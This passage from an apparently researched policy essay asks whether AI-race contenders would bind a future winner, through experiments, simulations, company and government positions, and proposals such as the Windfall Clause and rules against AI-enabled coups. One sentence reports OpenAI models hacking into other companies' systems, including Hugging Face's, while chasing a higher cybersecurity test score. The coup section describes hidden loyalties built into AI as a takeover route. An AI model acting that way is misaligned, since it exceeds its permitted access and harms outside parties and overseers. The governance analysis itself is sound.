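Players may also reject an institution that would benefit them. In an experiment where rules needed unanimous approval, Schildberg-Hörisch found that people who disliked inequality often objected to rules that ignored differences in how much each player gained, even if their refusal made everyone poorer. In Forethought's model, a rival that is almost certain to lose should accept 1% of the resources, but people in Schildberg-Hörisch's experiment might well have turned down such an offer.

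Checks can also lose support after people have adopted them. In Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra's *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (2023), participants chose whether a legislature could block the executive. They were more likely to weaken the checks when the legislature was blocking a reform, whether the reform was harmful or beneficial. An AI treaty body that blocked most proposals might lose support in the same way, including from people it was protecting.

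In laboratory games like these, the experimenter counts the votes, pays the money and decides what cheating is possible. The winner cannot dismiss the experimenter. Simulations of AI races give the players more freedom to lie, spy and attack, but the outcomes of these simulations are much harder to measure.

### Racing to advanced AI around a table

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, in teams representing the US and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The players included students and people who worked at AI companies, think tanks and insurers. At least 39 sessions had some players with expert knowledge of AI or its governance, but the players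 are not a substitute for heads of state.

Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything from a treaty offer to a blockade, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice. The race ends with AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and another roll usually decides whether that AI is safe.

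Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams agreed to slow down or develop this AI jointly in only a "few games", without giving an exact number. After some of these agreements, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply. Cheating was harder if the teams had put effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity still cheated. When players portrayed national leaders more realistically, races often led to last-minute negotiations, but the players usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. The best outcomes came from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and agreeing on strict verification.

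Facilitators offered almost every team about to deploy the final AI a chance to wait. No team delayed because of an immediate safety concern, though many of the players already knew and talked about the shared risks. Some groups paused earlier, which often led to better results. As in the formal models, teams found it easier to hold back early than in the middle of a race.

The facilitators give several reasons to doubt that a winner would honour an agreement. A state that had promised to let others develop their own advanced AI could change its mind after winning. To prevent this, the parties would have to build safeguards into the AI and let inspectors confirm that they were there, which would mean opening their most sensitive national-security projects to a rival. Deception was common in the games, and teams regularly stole each other's research. A change from a Democratic to a Republican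 US president also usually damaged trust and existing agreements, though the facilitators admit that players were not good at switching between the two parties.

These are the facilitators' impressions, and the players' own reasons may have been different. The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided the results of many actions and wrote the paper with one other colleague. They had completed forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also regularly discussed their experiences with each other, so their judgements are not independent. How often players cheated depends partly on how easy the facilitators made it. Most players came from Europe and North America, including many who played Chinese officials. The games therefore cannot reliably show how often real governments would sign or break a deal, or at what odds a leader would stop negotiating.

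The simulated races suggest a reason for a leader to offer its rivals protection even when it expects to win. In quite a few games, the team in second place launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader from completing its AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that each state will keep its autonomy and values, whoever wins. Without one, the losing state may see its rival's success as a threat to its existence and decide that it has nothing to lose by attacking.

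Such a guarantee would protect the laggard if it lost and make it safer for the leader to finish the race. The leader could have more reason to offer it as its lead becomes obvious, because a desperate rival is more likely to attack. But that reason lasts only while the rival can still do serious damage, and the rival has to believe that the leader will keep its promise after that.

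## What AI companies and governments have accepted and refused

The contenders in the AI race have made very few agreements with each other. They have made more promises about their own conduct, and have already dropped some. Whether this record fits insurance theory depends partly on how close the race is.

### How open the race is

At the end of 2026, the leading American AI companies are close together, and Chinese companies are some months behind. In December 2025, Google's best model scored 154 on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, OpenAI's scored 152 and Anthropic's 150, with overlapping margins of error. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first among publicly available models on a different index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

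The companies' ranking also depends on the test. Epoch AI's November 2026 comparison, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that OpenAI's best model roughly tied with Anthropic's on benchmarks but scored 17 points lower on tasks from Epoch's own work. Companies may have better models they haven't released. None of them can be confident of leading in a year.

The estimates for China vary more. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses the seven-month figure and suggests that the incentives to sign an agreement may depend heavily on this gap. But Epoch's figure is based on models from 2025 or earlier.

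More recent figures compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison roughly indicates the national gap. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the next release, so the increase doesn't show that China is falling further behind.

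The gap is wider in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a longer lag in hacking ability than the four-month average. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (July 2026) reported that Moonshot's earlier model scored 32% on official British and American tests, against an average of 76% for top American models. But that result soon went out of date. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test on which its predecessor had scored 33% (The Next Web, October 2026).

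Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. This is consistent with the estimates in months, because a model can be four months late and still score nearly as well. The small difference in scores may matter more than the delay in ordinary commerce, but less in a race to start an intelligence explosion.

The gap may soon widen. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, has delayed its next flagship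 model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. These reports rely on unnamed people close to the companies, who may have reasons to exaggerate the damage.

A rough calculation suggests that slower releases would leave Moonshot further behind. If it is two months behind at each release and releases a model every six months, its newest model is on average five months behind. If it releases one a year, the average rises to eight months, close to the nine months that Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives as a possible gap. The true effect could be larger, since a company with less computing power would probably also be further behind on the day of release.

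None of these figures gives the odds of winning. Even a lead of several months could be nearly worthless if China can steal the leader's models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) stresses that the United States has no guarantee of winning, and quotes President Trump as saying that the country is leading China "and will continue to do so". If American officials believe him, they may see less need to insure against losing than the evidence justifies.

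### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI began with a fear that Google would win the AI race. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and in May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

The founders also feared each other. In 2017 Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, replied that they had started OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and should not create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) This is very close to Ginsburg's account of constitution-making. But the founders didn't agree on a structure that would keep them all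 at OpenAI, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

In the charter it published two months later, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

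The charter's promise to assist a rival does little to insure anyone against losing the race. It would help the likely winner finish sooner without requiring anything in return, such as a share of the benefits or a say in how the winner uses its AI. The stated reason for the promise is that a race late in AI development would leave too little time for safety precautions, which is the shared-danger motive.

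The promise is also easy to avoid. OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough to success. The promise is weakest in a tight race, when racing is most dangerous, because OpenAI can always reply that it is just as close as the rival. No rival signed the charter, and none has an obvious way to enforce it.

On 24 June 2026 the charter on OpenAI's website still included the promise, which had remained there after a major restructuring in October 2025. But the company had published a new set of principles in April, and Euronews (2026) noted that they do not mention stepping aside for another project. The new principles describe OpenAI as a much larger force in the world than it used to be. Altman still warns against concentrated power, and wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. He proposes sharing the technology widely so that nobody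 has the ring, which leaves OpenAI free to keep competing.

OpenAI's profit cap was a more substantial financial commitment. In 2019 the company created a for-profit arm that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The cap would hardly have mattered if OpenAI had become moderately successful, but it would have taken a great deal from investors if the company had come to dominate the economy.

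OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring replaced the profit cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Suppose investors' capped claims totaled $1 trillion and had priority over the nonprofit's. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, whereas a 26% stake would be worth $130 billion. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap, compared with $2.6 trillion from its stake plus whatever the warrant added. The two arrangements pay the same at about $1.35 trillion. The stake and warrant therefore give the nonprofit more if OpenAI does fairly well, but probably much less if it wins outright, the outcome insurance is supposed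 to cover.

Altman told staff in May 2025 that OpenAI's profit cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AI companies. So OpenAI dropped the cap when it thought the race had become more open. This doesn't contradict insurance theory, because the cap applied only to OpenAI and would not have protected it if Google had won. A contender that becomes less sure of winning has more reason to want limits on everybody, but no extra reason to keep a limit that applies only to itself.

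OpenAI's need for funding explains the timing at least as well. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could have halved its planned investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Claims Journal (2026) reports that SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the change. OpenAI also faced strong competition by then, and Google was slightly ahead on Epoch's index in December, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI dropped the cap because it was sure it would win.

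The loss of OpenAI's profit cap is much better evidence of a change in what the company was willing to give up than the new mission wording in its tax filings, which critics have emphasized. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) describes how the company removed the word "safely" from its mission. The 2022 version also described the mission as unconstrained by a need for financial return. But the new wording, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, is almost identical to the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

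Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, lists several remaining checks on OpenAI that came from agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit alone can appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, and a committee of the nonprofit can require the company to reduce risks. These terms come closer to a binding institution than anything in the charter because two state governments can hold OpenAI to them. But they are between OpenAI and the authorities, and give Google and Anthropic no rights.

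### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public purpose. The trust's current form appears in the documents Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Fortune described the documents that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

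Public shareholders have almost no control over Anthropic. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own holding company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing this vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

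This arrangement could restrain Anthropic if it won the race. Trustees with no shares would have less reason than investors to approve a profitable abuse of power, and they could replace most of the directors. The trust's power has no end date, but the trust can be amended. Its strength therefore depends on who can change it and how easily, as with Hungary's constitutional court.

The founders' special share prevents the people who buy the company from outvoting them. In this way it resembles the reforms that Hirschl attributes to threatened elites. Anthropic's founders would say that they are protecting the mission and not themselves. Their pledges to give away their wealth support this, but the pledges don't give up the power that the share provides.

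Neither the trust nor the special share helps a rival that loses to Anthropic, so pre-commitment theory fits this case better than insurance theory. A company that asks employees, customers and governments to trust it with dangerous technology has reason to make its promises harder to break, whatever its chances of winning the race.

In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped a promise, made in 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Altman's argument against the profit cap was similar. Both companies gave up a limit on themselves because their rivals had not accepted the same one. That gives them a reason to want common limits, and in 2026 both began to ask for some.

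### What the companies have asked of each other

OpenAI and Anthropic briefly tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, they later came close to a further testing agreement. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies dropped the deal after it had reached the contracts stage.

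Pressure for larger measures grew in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that each company could verify. In July OpenAI's models hacked into other companies' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its own training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare.

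On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman quickly supported it. OpenAI then revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026).

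These requests concern how fast and how safely companies develop AI, not how the winner must treat the losers. A series of alarming incidents directly prompted them. Every company learned something from those incidents about a danger they share, but very little about who would win. The requests are therefore good evidence that shared danger can make rivals want common rules, but weak evidence that rivals want such rules as insurance against losing.

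American companies also face a legal obstacle to binding each other. Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might rule out a coordinated pause. Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI and relying largely on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

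The lack of formal agreements therefore doesn't prove that the companies don't want them. But antitrust law doesn't stop a company from asking Congress for a rule that would protect losers, such as a tax on the winner's profits or guaranteed access to its models. The public campaign of 2026 focused on pace instead.

A law can bind rival companies to the same rules without an agreement between them, so the laws a company supports are also evidence of what it wants. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory federal tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government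 should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In a reply carried by the newsletter The Code, Anthropic's side pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and added that Anthropic's preferred way of pacing AI would slow only the very best models and let others catch up. This answers the complaint for small companies, but less so for OpenAI or Google, which would face the same limits and might have to stay in whatever position they held when the rules took effect.

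Some AI companies have already, in a sense, insured themselves against losing the race by buying shares in their rivals. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, and a few weeks later agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. If Anthropic wins, Google will share in the gains, and Anthropic cannot cancel Google's shares without breaking ordinary company law.

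Google and Microsoft had commercial reasons for these investments, since both sell computing power to the companies they invest in. The investments would also protect only their wealth if another company won the race. Google's stake came with no votes and no board seat, so it gives Google no say in what Anthropic would do with its AI after winning. The shares would be worth little if the winner became too powerful for courts to control.

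### What Washington and Beijing have said

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. He warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained of chip shortages and restrictions on the exchange of talent. President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal that November at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders.

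China asked mainly for access, development and a role in writing the rules, which fits the game-theory models in which shared knowledge suits the side that is behind. But the organisation it described would not obviously bind a winner. Li did not propose inspectors for Chinese data centres or an authority that could overrule Beijing.

The United States has rejected global control much more openly. In February 2025 it refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, which China signed. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the message at a summit in India in February 2026, although the United States endorsed that summit's voluntary declaration. In the same month the United States and Paraguay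 cast the only votes against the membership of a new, purely advisory UN scientific panel on AI.

The United States and China have sometimes taken the same position. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain endorsed a declaration on the military use of AI, but neither the United States nor China did. China was unwilling to accept even a non-binding statement about the uses of AI that it probably cares about most.

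Direct talks between the United States and China have gone further than multilateral ones. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. An incident channel helps both sides if an AI system escapes or attacks the wrong target, and neither has to give up an advantage to use it.

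Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a more specific version, in which humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

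The accounts are compatible, but they commit nobody to much. "Human control" could rule out autonomous weapons, or it could mean only that somebody approves a plan that AI has written. It also leaves open which humans are in control, so a government that used AI to dominate its rival would comply fully as long as its own officials remained in charge.

The United States also tried to extend its lead during the talks. Its new rule on overseas chips took effect on 19 November. On the same day, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". A country that led the race but wanted insurance against China would have reason to trade access to chips for binding limits. The United States has not publicly offered such a trade, though it may yet do so, since it can use the restrictions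 to bargain.

### Whether the laggard asks and the leader refuses

The simplest version of the theory predicts that contenders who are behind will ask for rules and those who are ahead will resist them.

| Contender | Position in late 2026 | Asked for or accepted | Refused or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First or nearly first | An outside trust, mandatory tests, government help with pacing | Its own promise to pause |
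| OpenAI | Close to first | Control by a nonprofit, help with pacing | Its profit cap |
| United States | Several months ahead of China | Talks and an incident channel | UN oversight, the 2026 military declaration |
| China | Several months behind | A world cooperation body, the same talks and channel | The 2026 military declaration |

The two governments partly fit the prediction, but the companies fit it badly. Anthropic asked for regulation when it was clearly behind OpenAI and asked for more in 2026, when it had reached the front. If it had wanted rules mainly as protection against losing, its interest should have faded. Its founders' beliefs about the dangers of AI explain its consistency better, although Anthropic has a reputation for caution and can also expect to gain from rules that reward it.

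OpenAI's promises weakened as its early lead shrank. Investors' demands and competition explain this more easily than growing confidence that it would win the race.

Changes in the American position over time also make it look less like a response to the country's lead. In 2023 the United States signed a declaration on AI risks alongside China at Bletchley Park in England, and in March 2024 it led the UN's first general resolution on AI. Neither was binding, but the American tone was far more cooperative than it became under Trump in 2025. On the day he took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which Raschka puts only 130 days behind the frontier. Under the theory, a rival that close should have made the United States more interested in common rules, but the new administration decided to race harder.

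The refusal is also part of a wider policy. The Trump administration has left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement for reasons unrelated to American leadership in AI. A government that generally dislikes international bodies would probably reject one for AI whether it was ahead or behind in the race.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dismissed the idea of a federal regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that it would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). This argument applies to rules that bind only Americans. Rules that also bound China would meet the objection if inspectors could check compliance, but they would require the kind of international body that the administration has ruled out.

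China's position has other explanations. China gives up little by proposing a world organisation in Shanghai, and the proposal appeals to developing countries that resent American control of the technology. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Chinese leaders may want better access to chips and markets, and may not think they need protection from a winner who takes everything.

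Other laggards don't always ask for binding rules either. Russia is far behind both countries in AI, but it has resisted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat (November 2026). It may be counting on those weapons to make up for other weaknesses, like the laggard that refuses a pause in some models of AI races.

Shared danger explains the most recent changes better than the odds of winning do. In September 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. Reuters reported that by early November he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. The American lead had not obviously shrunk between those dates, and the new chip rule was about to make it more secure. But AI systems had broken into companies' networks during the summer, and the people building these systems had publicly asked for help.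 In November, *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of China's Communist Party, also warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

The lack of any agreement to protect the loser might also have little to do with who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Policymakers who don't believe superintelligence is coming have little reason to insure against losing the race to build it. If disbelief is the main obstacle, interest in such an agreement could grow as AI improves, even while one side's lead becomes clearer.

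## Proposals to bind the contenders before the outcome is known

Researchers have drafted several agreements to bind the winner of the AI race. They differ in what the winner would have to give up and how early everyone would have to agree on the terms.

| Proposal | Parties | What a winner would owe | When the parties settle the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource-sharing treaty | The US and China | A fixed share of future resources | While either could still win |
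| Windfall Clause | AI companies | Part of any extremely large profits | Before any company expects such profits |
| Rules against AI-enabled coups | Governments and AI companies in one country | Shared control of the most powerful AI | While nobody knows who could seize power |
| Convention on the intelligence explosion | The US and countries that pause with it | Whatever the convention decides | As the explosion begins |

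### A treaty to share future resources

Of these proposals, the treaty that Forethought describes would require the most from the contenders. The US and China would agree on a fixed division of future resources before either knew which of them would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they would install automated systems to monitor and enforce the agreement. Both should accept an equal split if their odds of winning are close to even. The winner would then have to give up half of what it could otherwise have taken for itself, which might have been everything.

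Forethought also gives reasons for outsiders to want the treaty. A single autocrat with all the power could impose one set of values on everyone, with no escape. With two systems, people could compare them, and each side could concede what it cared less about in return for what it valued most. This diversity would be modest, though, since the treaty gives other countries no guarantees.

A narrower treaty could cover only certain resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests rules on claiming resources in space that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments would give up nothing until then. If the rules clearly outlawed exclusive claims, other countries might also be more willing to stop a land grab while they still could.

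### The Windfall Clause

Companies could make a similar conditional promise about their profits. Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page, and O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out the details in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company that signed would be legally required to give away part of its profits if they reached a level no company has ever reached.

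The payment rule works like income tax brackets, except that it measures a company's annual pre-tax profits as a share of world economic output.

| Part of the company's profits, as a share of world output | Portion it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, or almost 10% of its profit. In 2020 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. The 1% bracket is partly meant to get a company used to paying, which would make it harder to argue later that it had never meant the promise seriously.

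Signing looks cheap because the payments are unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 that has a 1% chance of earning those profits by 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they estimate the expected cost of signing at $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year. The company would also benefit immediately if the promise helped it recruit researchers or made governments less likely to impose heavy taxes.

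The low expected cost matters legally too. Directors of American companies have to act in the company's interest, which limits how much they can give away. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were probably reasonable pay at the time but brought him more than $5.3 billion when he exercised them.

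But the expected cost rises steeply as a company gets closer to winning. By the same method, a company with an even chance of earning these profits within five years would face an expected cost of about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company with a clear prospect of such profits is less likely to sign, so they call the project time-sensitive. They also suggest that companies with better chances could promise less, much as a leader gets better terms in the bargaining models.

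The Windfall Clause is a poor form of insurance for the contenders, because the money would go to good causes and not to defeated rivals. It would do more for people in countries with no AI industry, whom a deal between the contenders would probably leave out. It also covers only money, so a company that gave away half of its profits could still use its AI to dominate everyone else.

The clause might nevertheless make the race safer. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add it to Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams that cut safety to win. If the winner has to give away much of the prize, losing matters less and companies take fewer risks. The clause applies only if every competitor signs, so nobody has to make the promise alone.

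The main example has two companies, each of which considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. If both know each other's capabilities when they race, the formulas give a 23% chance of disaster. The chance falls to zero if both have promised beforehand to give away the whole prize. Both companies also expect to do better with this promise, as long as they consider giving the prize to good causes less than about 40% as bad as a disaster.

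Companies could also sign after learning who is ahead. The figures below are new calculations using the paper's formulas. They assume a company that considers the donations exactly 40% as bad as a disaster, and the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Chance of disaster without the clause | Pledge needed for full safety | Leader's expected payoff without and with the clause |
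|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 87% of the prize | 0.20 and 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% of the prize | 0.80 and 0.88 |
| 0.5 or more | 0% | None | 1.00, and less with any pledge |

Here the clause protects the leader against a shared danger. A leader that is far enough ahead can be careful without the clause and still keep its lead. The leader therefore gains less from the clause as its lead grows, and beyond a certain point it gains nothing.

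Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to leave a clause they had agreed to early once they learned each other's capabilities, although the leader would want to weaken it. This seems too optimistic for their main example. By a new calculation, a leader that had pledged the whole prize would be better off without the clause in about 72% of races. A leader that had pledged only 20% would still be better off without it in about 59%, mainly because the leader is often far enough ahead to be safe anyway.

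A company that wanted to escape the clause might move its profits to a subsidiary, pay them out to shareholders or sell its AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that the clause can cover subsidiaries, that a company must meet its debts before it pays dividends, and that the proceeds of a sale would count as profit. These safeguards work only if courts can still enforce a contract against the winner, which Bova and colleagues note may no longer be possible. A company can also abandon its promise before the race is decided, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it dropped the profit cap that O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a precedent.

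### Rules against seizing power within a country

Contenders in one country can rely on existing courts and police to enforce an agreement. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposes rules to stop a small group from using AI to take over its own country. Even dictators need soldiers and officials who will obey them, but AI could replace these people with systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company could also build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover.

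The proposed rules would limit both politicians and companies:

- AI systems must follow the law, and must refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties or get around a company's security.
- No individual may control enough military AI to stage a coup, and the armed forces must buy their AI from several independent developers.
- Government AI must not serve the interests of a party.
- Companies must share AI that is good at strategy widely, or at least with their own staff, auditors and legislators from all the major parties.

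A company that won the race would have to give outside auditors access to its models and training data, and its security would have to guard against its own senior executives as well as foreign spies. A president would have to accept that military AI might refuse an illegal order.

Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support such rules while they don't know who will be able to seize power. This is close to Ginsburg's original theory. A president has to consider that the next president may come from the other party, and the head of an AI company has to consider that a rival may gain the ability to seize power first. Even a fairly small risk justifies insurance, because people who lost power in this way might never get it back.

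A company can quickly adopt or drop the rules as its own policy, whereas laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal. Forethought favours contracts between governments and AI companies as a practical middle course, because neither side can change them alone. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. Some of the rules would also slow useful work, which a leader could cite as the reason for dropping them.

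However, the rules might deter people who don't yet plan to seize power. Forethought suggests that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so the rules would help if they prevented such opportunities. To do that, the rules would have to be in force before AI could help much with a coup.

### A pause and a convention as the explosion begins

In January 2026 William MacAskill proposed agreeing on a procedure now and leaving most of the terms until later. The United States would promise to stop developing frontier AI for one month when an intelligence explosion began. During that month it would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police.

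A panel of experts would decide when the intelligence explosion had begun, using technical benchmarks and economic data as guidelines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a similar trigger, when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal American models. MacAskill expects that the United States would still have the final say, and compares this to its role in writing the UN Charter.

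The date has to be late enough for politicians to take the explosion seriously and get good advice from AI, but early enough that no country is far more powerful than all the others. At that point, rivals could still threaten to steal models, withhold essential equipment or even use nuclear weapons.

The plan assumes that the United States is well over a month ahead, because a pause could threaten a smaller lead. The American delegates would therefore arrive knowing that their country would probably win, which is when it has the least reason to protect itself against losing. MacAskill gives three reasons why the United States might take part anyway.

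The convention could make other countries less likely to steal American models, cut off supplies or attack before the United States had finished. As in the simulated races, this gives the United States a reason to keep the treaties only while a rival can still do serious damage. After that, it may no longer need to keep them.

MacAskill also expects political leaders to be uneasy about the explosion, because they are at the top of their own countries and cannot predict whether they will stay there. Even if their country were ahead in the AI race, they would still want insurance against losing power. A similar motive may have restrained rival factions of South Africa's ruling party. It gives leaders a better reason to accept domestic limits on power than to share resources with China.

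The last reason is that leaders care about values as well as narrow national interest. The United States would give up only a small part of an enormous gain in wealth by sharing, so even a moderate commitment to fairness might be enough to motivate it. This depends heavily on who is president. The American position on international AI rules changed a good deal between 2024 and 2025, although the country was ahead in AI throughout.

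MacAskill concedes that a one-month pause could be too much for a country that leads by only a few months. Epoch AI estimates that China has recently lagged by about four months on average, which is within that range. If AI research effort were growing 25-fold a year, a rival that secretly ignored the pause would increase its effort by about 31% in that month. If the intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, the convention would probably meet too late.

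AI researchers could pressure the United States by agreeing to stop work if it broke its promise to pause. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that they will lose most of this influence once AI has automated their research. If the pause is due when AI has automated half of that work, their threat will already be much weaker by then.

### What could hold a winner to the terms

A resource-sharing treaty would have to work without a court to enforce it. Forethought argues that enforcement need not be perfect, because a sufficiently attractive deal is worth some risk of failure. The risk a government should accept depends on its odds of winning.

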